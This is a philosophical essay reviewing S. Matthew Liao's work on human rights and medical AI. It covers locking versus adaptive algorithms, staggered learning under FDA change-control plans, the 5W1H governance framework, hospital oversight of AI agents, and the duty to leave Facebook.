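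Without basic health people would lack those capacities, so Liao considers it a fundamental condition, and people have a human right to it. He adds that a right to something brings with it a right to the essential means of getting it. People therefore have a right to basic health care, by which he means an adequate system for diagnosing, preventing and treating diseases, injuries and disabilities. Bodily integrity, or control over one's own body, is a separate fundamental condition. A doctor who implants a device without the patient's consent violates it even if the device improves the patient's health.

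In *Human Rights and Public Health Ethics* (2019), Liao applies the same theory to public health. According to the abstract of the chapter version on NYU's page, the right to basic health also brings rights to adequate nutrition and basic education. The duties fall on individuals as well as institutions, and the 2016 paper explains how they can share them. Those able to set up a health system, usually states and large corporations, have the primary duty to do so. Everyone else has an associate duty to help, for example by paying taxes, and those who cannot do all that a duty requires must still do what they can. In normal circumstances, nobody has to give up their own fundamental conditions. On this view, a large company that makes medical AI has duties to promote health as well as a duty not to damage it.

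### Four types of medical algorithm

Liao classifies medical algorithms by where they operate and by whether they advise people or make their own decisions.

| | Advises a human | Makes its own decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the body | Type III: a biosensor that monitors a patient and reports to her doctor | Type I: a smart pill that chooses which drug to release and when |
| Outside the body | Type IV: an assistant that helps a radiologist read scans | Type II: a robot surgeon that operates without human control |

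An algorithm inside the body can directly disrupt vital processes, and putting it there may threaten bodily integrity. An algorithm that makes its own decisions can go against people's wishes, or harm them before anyone can stop it. A smart pill raises both concerns and a radiology assistant raises neither, though Liao allows that there may be other reasons to worry about the assistant.

This classification does not track risk very well. A robot surgeon counts as outside the body even though it cuts into patients. Type IV algorithms can also do serious harm. Liao gives the example of an algorithm that the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using in 2016 to determine how many hours of home care some disabled people should receive. It seems to belong to Type IV, since it ran outside the body and made recommendations to officials. The algorithm coded cerebral palsy incorrectly and did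 not account for diabetes. The department followed its recommendations and drastically cut many people's hours, and several of them ended up in hospital. A judge eventually ordered the department to stop using it. It makes little difference that an algorithm only advises officials or clinicians if they routinely defer to it.

### The case for locking

A locked algorithm always gives the same output for the same input, while an adaptive one keeps learning while it is in use. Liao argues there is good reason to lock Types I, II and III, at least for now.

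A smart pill could measure a patient's blood pressure and release a drug. If its algorithm is locked, a given reading always leads to the same dose. An adaptive algorithm could change the dose as it learned from her responses. If it raised the dose slightly in the week she started exercising and her blood pressure fell, it might count the whole fall as an effect of the drug and keep raising the dose until she fainted.

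Designers could instead keep the algorithm adaptive and control its environment. Liao suggests restricting an adaptive robot surgeon to tasks that it performs very accurately, such as incisions or suturing. But a living body changes constantly, so nobody can hold the pill's environment fixed. He concludes that, other things being equal, the pill's designers should lock its algorithm.

Changes in a patient's body are also a reason not to lock the algorithm. A pill with a locked algorithm can respond to a new reading, but it cannot learn that the same reading now calls for a smaller dose because the patient's kidneys have weakened. Designers who foresaw this could have the pill measure kidney function too. If they did not, the pill will keep making the same mistake, even though locking prevents it from learning new ones.

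Liao's distrust of adaptive algorithms comes from his more general view that current deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, picks up superficial associations rather than causes or other real features of the world. His main evidence is that small changes to an input can fool such networks. In one experiment, researchers changed a single pixel in a picture of a car and the network classified it as a dog. Other researchers have fooled medical systems in similar ways.

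These attacks support testing networks more than locking them. The researchers attacked networks that had already finished training, and a locked network that mistakes an altered picture of a car for a dog will make the same mistake every time it is shown that picture.

The premise that networks learn only superficial features is also out of date as a claim about deep learning in general. As early as 2022, Awad and colleagues, including Liao, wrote that image-recognition networks learn representations at several levels, analogous to those in human vision. A network could have such representations and still be fooled by one-pixel attacks, but their existence does not fit well with the premise. Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health*, cite deep learning systems that predict protein structure and help to discover antibiotics, as well as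 language models that reason step by step and search for information. Superficial associations alone seem unlikely to explain all of these abilities.

Newer models also weaken Liao's complaint that deep learning gives no explanations. He imagines a network that gives a patient a 70% chance that his tumour will become malignant, without citing his age or history of cancer as reasons. A current language model can offer such reasons, although they may not be what produced the prediction. Awad and colleagues point out that people's explanations of their own decisions are only sometimes accurate, so doctors have a similar limitation.

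Liao's worry is still reasonable for particular devices. Algorithms trained on chest X-rays mostly from one gender did worse on the other. Prince and colleagues warn that a system might become more accurate for patients of European ancestry while doing worse for patients of African ancestry. Good average results can hide such failures. The same paper cites a model that outperformed radiologists at breast cancer screening, which is consistent with Liao's view, since he begins his own paper with AI that diagnoses some cancers better than doctors do.

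Some critics think accuracy is enough for medical AI, because doctors have long prescribed aspirin and lithium without fully understanding why they work. Liao answers that people at least knew that something in willow bark reduced fever, whereas deep learning cannot track causes. This conflates whether an algorithm tracks causes in the body with whether we know the effects of using it. People learned about willow bark by giving it to the sick and watching what happened. A clinical trial can similarly establish that patients do better when their doctors use an algorithm, even if the algorithm does not track causes.

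### Staggered learning and the FDA

Liao wants to keep the benefits of learning, so he proposes "staggered learning", in which the adaptive algorithm keeps learning but does not immediately apply what it has learned. The smart pill would keep releasing doses under its locked rule while a second version calculated the doses it would have given instead. Developers would verify and validate the new rule, then install it as the next locked version. Before the pill changed the patient's dose, they would have a chance to notice that she had taken up exercise.

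US regulation already allows something similar. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. But the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the law now lets manufacturers make certain planned changes without a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts: the specific changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. FDA's 2025 version keeps this structure. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may face legal action.

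Staggered learning closely resembles a plan in which people review each update. The FDA fills in details that Liao leaves open by having the manufacturer set the criteria for an acceptable update in advance, keep test data separate from training data, and stay within the device's intended use.

The agency is also more permissive than Liao. It will consider plans for automatic updates, even continuous ones, and suggests that manufacturers define limits for them. Updates may also differ between patients. A plan for the smart pill could therefore let it adjust a patient's dose within a narrow range, if the FDA judged that the benefits justified the risks. This case-by-case approach seems better than a presumption in favour of locking three of the four types, because an adaptive pill that can vary a dose by only 2% may well be safer than an inadequately tested locked pill.

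Updates also raise a question about consent, because a patient who agreed to the first version of a pill's algorithm may not have agreed to later ones. The FDA recommends that the label mention the authorised plan and explain that updates may change how the device performs. Liao's principle of autonomy seems to require that patients also understand this and be able to refuse an update.

RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports on research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who examined devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices were not using these plans.

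### A right to medical AI?

Liao's proposals are meant to protect patients from bad algorithms, but patients can also suffer from lacking access to a good one. Prince and colleagues argue that the right to health may require states to invest in medical AI and to avoid restricting it unnecessarily. They start from international law, which recognises a right to the highest attainable standard of health and requires states to realise it progressively, as their resources allow. Technology raises the attainable standard, so vaccines became part of what the right to health requires once they were effective and affordable. The same could happen with AI that makes care much more efficient or does what no other method can.

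One of their examples is a system from Singapore that grades MRI scans for lumbar spinal stenosis, a potentially debilitating condition of the lower back. The system saves radiologists time where there are plenty of them, and in a rural area with none, it could identify patients who need a specialist and would otherwise go undiagnosed.

Liao's premises lead to a similar conclusion in the rural case. If people have a right to basic health care, and the system is an essential means of providing it there, they have a right to the system. States and corporations would have the primary duty to supply it. Liao's argument covers less than that of Prince and colleagues because it applies only to essential means. Theirs also covers AI that delivers existing care much more efficiently, provided that it is cost-effective and that the state has weighed it against other needs and rights.

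They also accept slightly worse care when many more people gain access, and they criticise the European Union's AI Act for regulating risks without weighing benefits. Liao holds that benefits to others typically cannot override a right, which seems to forbid such trade-offs. But the people who would gain access also have a right to health care, and his theory offers little help when rights conflict. In *Human rights and Artificial Intelligence in healthcare-related settings*, Molbæk-Steensig and Scheinin (2025) propose a structured method for reconciling rights in this area. It considers both what states must not do and what they must provide.

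Liao could accommodate some of these trade-offs through his claim that people have a right not to face "undue" risk from an algorithm. Whether a risk is undue depends partly on the alternative. A system that makes more mistakes than a specialist may be unacceptable in a hospital that has specialists but still be the best care available in a remote clinic.

Locking could make that clinic's position worse. Prince and colleagues note that a poorer country would need to train the Singapore system further on local scans to get the best accuracy, and many such countries have too few digital records for this. Staggered learning would let developers adapt the system safely, but somebody would have to pay to collect the scans and test each new version. If the system is essential to basic health care there, Liao's account of duties implies that governments and companies that can afford this work should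 pay for it.

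## Governing frontier AI and chatbots

Even if governments and companies have duties to provide safe medical AI, someone has to decide what rules they must follow and who enforces them. In *Navigating the Complexities of AI and Digital Governance*, Liao, Haykel and colleagues (2025) propose analysing any plan for regulating AI through six questions, which they call the 5W1H framework:

- What should regulators regulate: data, algorithms, particular sectors or levels of risk?
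- Why: for ethical reasons, to secure legal compliance, to correct market failures or to serve national interests?
- Who should regulate: industry, government or the public?
- When: upstream, while developers are building a system; downstream, once people are using it; or throughout its life?
- Where: locally, nationally or internationally?
- How: through hard regulation, such as binding law, or soft regulation, such as voluntary standards?

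They use the questions to compare the European Union's comprehensive, risk-based AI Act with the fragmented, sector-by-sector American approach. Liao chose the same comparison for a public talk at Oxford, announced for June 2026 (Blavatnik School of Government, 2026). The Arkansas home-care algorithm shows why the difference matters. The FDA examines algorithms that count as medical devices, but a program that calculates benefits probably isn't one. The EU's Act classes AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits as high-risk.

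The six questions make it easier to see where two proposals differ, but they do not determine which is better. Judging that requires answering the "why" question and using the answer to guide the others. NYU lists a second 2025 piece, "A Human Rights Approach to AI and Digital Governance", by Liao, Cheung and Matalon. Its title indicates Liao's preferred answer to the "why" question.

Liao's theory of human rights suggests answers to several of the other questions. Regulators should be concerned with anything that threatens the fundamental conditions for a good life, whatever the sector or technique. States and large corporations would have the primary duties, as they do in health care. Voluntary standards would not be enough on their own, because a company can abandon them, and a rightholder should not have to depend on its goodwill. The theory gives less guidance on timing, though the case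 for acting before deployment is obvious when a system could kill people.

### Objections to rights-based governance

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha also defends human rights as a moral compass for AI. In *Beyond a Human Rights-based approach to AI Governance*, she responds to the criticisms that human rights are too Western, too individualistic, too narrow in scope and too abstract. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) describes her replies.

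Critics who call human rights too Western see applying them worldwide as a continuation of imperialism. Smuha replies that countries from across the world agreed to the Universal Declaration through diplomacy, and that the rights ought to be universal even though states often violate them. The first point is weak, because much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule when the Declaration was adopted in 1948 and had no vote. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) has a better reply. It concedes that Western states and organisations have sometimes used human rights claims strategically, but observes that people now often invoke human rights to defend their ability to govern themselves.

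Liao's account does not depend on the history, since he bases human rights on what human beings need rather than on what states have agreed. His distinction between the aim of a right and its object also leaves room for local variation. For example, a patient might make an informed decision about a medical device alone with her doctor in one country and with her family in another. This partly meets the demand in *Cultural differences as excuses* (2020) that a human rights approach to AI take cultural values into account.

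The distinction is less useful when people disagree about the aims themselves. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a Chinese model of AI governance that puts more weight on collective interests and treats AI as a driver of social stability. A government that used AI to steer its citizens' choices for the sake of stability would be denying that people need autonomy, rather than providing autonomy in a local form. Liao can respond with his argument for a right to autonomy, but Cruft's worry about liberal imperialism is also strongest here.

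Smuha responds to the charge of individualism by arguing that free, healthy and educated people are more willing to care about the good of society, and that the law already balances most rights against the interests of others. Her later paper, *Beyond the Individual* (Smuha, 2021), makes the charge harder to dismiss by arguing that AI can cause societal harm that is not reducible to harm to individuals or groups. For example, democracy might suffer if recommendation algorithms gradually made it harder for voters to agree on basic facts, even though no single voter could show that she had lost anything. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), finds that EU rules focus on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and miss the cumulative societal effects of lawful systems.

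Liao has a partial answer because his fundamental conditions include options, which depend on social institutions. If AI destroyed an institution that people needed for learning or forming relationships, it would threaten each person's rights. But public debate could get much worse and still leave everyone with enough of the fundamental conditions. In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha proposes rights to obtain information, go to court and take part in public decisions about AI without first proving individual harm. Liao could accept these as status rights, like the right to a fair hearing.

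Critics call human rights too narrow a basis for governing AI, partly because they bind states and not the companies that build most AI. Smuha points out that states increasingly enforce these rights against private corporations. Liao makes the stronger claim that corporations have human rights duties whether or not a state imposes them, though companies can easily ignore a duty that no state enforces. Other critics find human rights too centred on human beings. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* answers that one can insist on human rights without thinking that nothing else matters. Liao can add that some future AIs might be rightholders themselves, in which case governance based only on *human* rights would leave them out.

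Liao's view is most vulnerable to the objection that it is too abstract. Smuha considers abstractness an advantage, because broad principles can apply to unforeseen technologies, and courts and legislators can turn them into concrete rules over time. But her reply relies on institutions that already interpret legal rights, and no court has ever had to decide what counts as a "basic activity". Smuha also warns that rights-based governance will fall short without more concrete legal rules and better enforcement, and that warning applies more strongly to a philosophical theory.

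Liao's theory can also be used to criticise the law. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that the Universal Declaration cannot replace ethics, and Liao would agree, since he rejects one of the rights it contains. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) questions whether European talk of rights shows that the EU's AI rules embody fundamental rights, and emphasises how much European regulation balances interests and reduces risks. On Liao's theory, a rule does not treat a person's fundamental conditions as hers by right if it lets ordinary benefits to others outweigh them.

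### AI Ethics 2.0

In February 2026, NYU hosted a summit on frontier AI with KAIST, a South Korean university of science and technology. NYU School of Global Public Health's *Governance is a Grind* (2026) reports that Liao moderated the related public panel, "Who Should Decide AI's Future?". The speakers included the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, the constitutional lawyer Kenji Yoshino and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. They discussed gaps in the governance of frontier AI, lessons from other countries' arrangements, and what is politically possible now.

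The summit's working groups assumed that a lack of comprehensive regulation does not excuse a lack of governance. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby, in *AI Ethics 2.0*, apply this premise to hospitals. Their editorial appeared in the July 2026 issue of the *American Journal of Bioethics*. The first wave of AI ethics, they write, asked whether a particular model was fair, transparent and respectful of privacy. They think those questions still matter but are insufficient for AI agents, which plan tasks in several steps, use other software and remember earlier interactions. Such systems raise four further problems:

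- Dynamism: a system can update, drift or develop new behaviour, so a system that was low-risk when a hospital installed it may not stay that way.
- Autonomy: the longer a system acts without supervision, the more room there is for unintended consequences, partly because it may go beyond its original task.
- Interaction: systems that share data and trigger one another's actions can create risks that none of them would create alone.
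- Context-dependence: the same system may be safe in one setting and dangerous in another, depending on its users, its independence and whether anyone can reverse its decisions.

Hospitals are already trying out such agents. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby cite a study in *NEJM AI* in which 43% of surveyed health systems were piloting them but only 3% had moved them into live clinical workflows. They also report that Hippocratic AI's voice agents, which phone patients to schedule tests and follow up on care, have logged more than 115 million clinical interactions across more than 50 health systems. These figures seem to conflict, but both could be right if the survey was earlier or did not count phone calls as clinical workflows. Either way, the 3% figure is a poor guide to how many patients already talk to chatbots.

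Liao and Blumenthal-Barby recommend four steps:

1. Hospitals should set up permanent bodies with ethical, clinical and technical expertise and the power to approve, restrict, suspend or withdraw AI systems. The editorial puts the share of health systems with an enterprise-wide strategy for governing AI at 18%.
2. They should keep monitoring and reviewing systems after approval, plan in advance for failures, and let clinicians report problems without being punished.
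3. Medical and nursing boards, specialty societies and other professional associations should require their members to show that they are competent to use AI.
4. Hospitals should treat buying AI as an ethical decision. Their contracts should provide for transparency, audits and the reporting of incidents, and should settle whether the vendor or the hospital is liable. The average buying cycle has fallen from 8.0 to 6.6 months, which the editorial says leaves less time for scrutiny.

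These steps suit dynamism and context-dependence well. Continuing review can detect changes in a system, and a hospital knows its own patients and staff better than a national regulator does. The steps do much less to address interaction. If a hospital's scheduling agent exchanges data with an insurer's agent, the hospital can inspect only its own agent.

A local body might also never see some of the systems it should review. In the abstract of a 2021 paper, Liao and his co-authors warned that big data projects can fall outside the remit of research ethics committees. Hospital AI could escape review in a similar way, because when a vendor adds an agent to software that a hospital already uses, there may be no new purchase to prompt a review. Epic Systems, whose products serve about 38% of US inpatient facilities, has deployed agents that communicate with patients and clinicians and manage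 billing.

### Deference and updates

People who rely on automated advice may stop checking it properly, which researchers call automation bias. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby cite a systematic review in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for flawed computer advice in 6% of cases. They also cite a randomised crossover study, which tested the same clinicians under different conditions and found that those at every level of expertise were vulnerable. They expect the problem to become considerably worse with frontier AI because it is more persuasive and more involved in clinical work.

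The 6% figure shows that having a doctor make the final decision is an imperfect safeguard. It does not show that clinicians would do better without the advice, because we would also need to know how often good advice corrected a clinician's mistake. The crossover study also casts some doubt on the third recommendation. If even experts defer too readily, teaching clinicians about the limitations of AI may not be enough, although expertise in medicine does not imply expertise in AI.

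Liao's 2023 paper classifies algorithms that are outside the body and only advise people as raising neither of his two main concerns. Automation bias makes the difference between advising and deciding matter less than this classification implies. The paper and the editorial do not contradict each other, though, because Liao left room for other reasons to worry.

The editorial describes a pilot at Oxford University Hospitals that illustrates the difficulty. A system called TrustedMDT prepares cases for meetings where doctors from several specialties discuss each cancer patient. One agent summarises the patient's records, another determines the stage of the cancer, and a third drafts a treatment plan for the doctors to review. If the first agent leaves out a biopsy result, the other two may build on the incomplete summary, and the doctors will then receive a plan that fits the summary. They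 could discover the mistake only by going back to the records, which is the work the system was supposed to save them. In 2023 Liao would have put TrustedMDT in his least worrying category.

The editorial also departs from Liao's earlier argument for locking algorithms that act on their own, which would include a voice agent that phones patients without supervision. In 2026 he and Blumenthal-Barby assume that hospitals will use continuously updating systems, and recommend monitoring them.

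Staggered learning could reconcile the two positions if the hospital reviewed each new version of a voice agent before patients encountered it. This review would be safer than monitoring alone, which may detect a bad update only after it has affected patients. The hospital could require the review in its contract, though the editorial does not list this term.

Even so, locking would achieve less for an agent than for a smart pill. An agent's input may include its memory of earlier conversations, the results of its searches and messages from other agents, so its behaviour can change from week to week even if nobody alters the underlying model. The editorial improves on the 2023 paper here, because hospitals would need to monitor an agent even if its vendor never updated it.

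The editorial does not argue from human rights, and the only rights it mentions are a hospital's rights to audit its vendors. An editorial has little room for theory, and hospital managers can accept its advice without accepting Liao's account of a good life. But the omission is a weakness, because the recommendations include almost nothing about what patients themselves may demand. Liao's principle of autonomy seems to require that someone who gets a call from a voice agent be told that it is an AI and be able to ask for a human instead. None of the four steps requires this, and the governance bodies do not have to include patients.

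### Facebook and children's privacy

Liao has also written about what ordinary users owe others when a technology company causes harm. The *New York Times* published his essay "Do You Have a Moral Duty to Leave Facebook?" on 24 November 2018, according to Currier (2018), and Gulf News reprinted it as *Fakebook or Facebook*. The essay followed reports that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested users' data and that Facebook had spread hate speech against the Rohingya in Myanmar.

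Liao argues that even Facebook users who only share photos of their cats are implicated. Their presence encourages friends to stay, and some of those friends may spread fake news. They also supply data that help Facebook refine its algorithms, just as a control group is essential to a drug trial without taking the drug. Staying may also resemble not paying taxes, because it can be wrong not to join a collective effort, in this case to protect democracy, even if one person makes little difference. The argument about data also applies to chatbots if their developers train new models on users' conversations. Someone who asks only for recipes may be helping to improve a product that others use to write propaganda.

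Liao nevertheless decided to stay on Facebook for the time being. He thought everyone would have a duty to leave if the company crossed a moral "red line", for example by intentionally helping to spread hate speech in Myanmar. The evidence suggested to him that Facebook had not intended this.

The political philosopher Ted Lechterman replied in *The Ethics of #DeleteFacebook* (2018), on the Blog of the APA, that complicity does not always require withdrawal. People who buy petrol and plastic indirectly support the Saudi regime and its war in Yemen, but they could respond by sending aid or campaigning for sanctions rather than giving up oil. Similarly, Facebook users may be better able to monitor and challenge the company if they stay. Liao could answer that leaving a social network is a far smaller sacrifice for most people than living without oil, and that his account of duties does not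 normally require people to give up their own fundamental conditions.

Lechterman's other objection is harder to answer. He thinks users may be complicit in effects that nobody at Facebook intended, such as echo chambers that even responsible executives could not prevent. Liao's comparison with taxes supports Lechterman here. If staying is wrong because a mass departure would protect democracy, it is wrong whether or not the executives intend to do damage. Their intentions affect how much we should blame them but have little bearing on what leaving would achieve. The red-line test also fits poorly with Liao's theory of human rights, since a company can deprive people of safety or liberty through carelessness.

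Liao also wrote "Kids Deserve Privacy Online. They're Not Getting It." with Claudia Passos-Ferreira. His theory of human rights offers one way to defend the title's claim. If children have a right to privacy whether or not they choose it, as they do to education, a company cannot justify collecting a ten-year-old's data because she clicked "accept".
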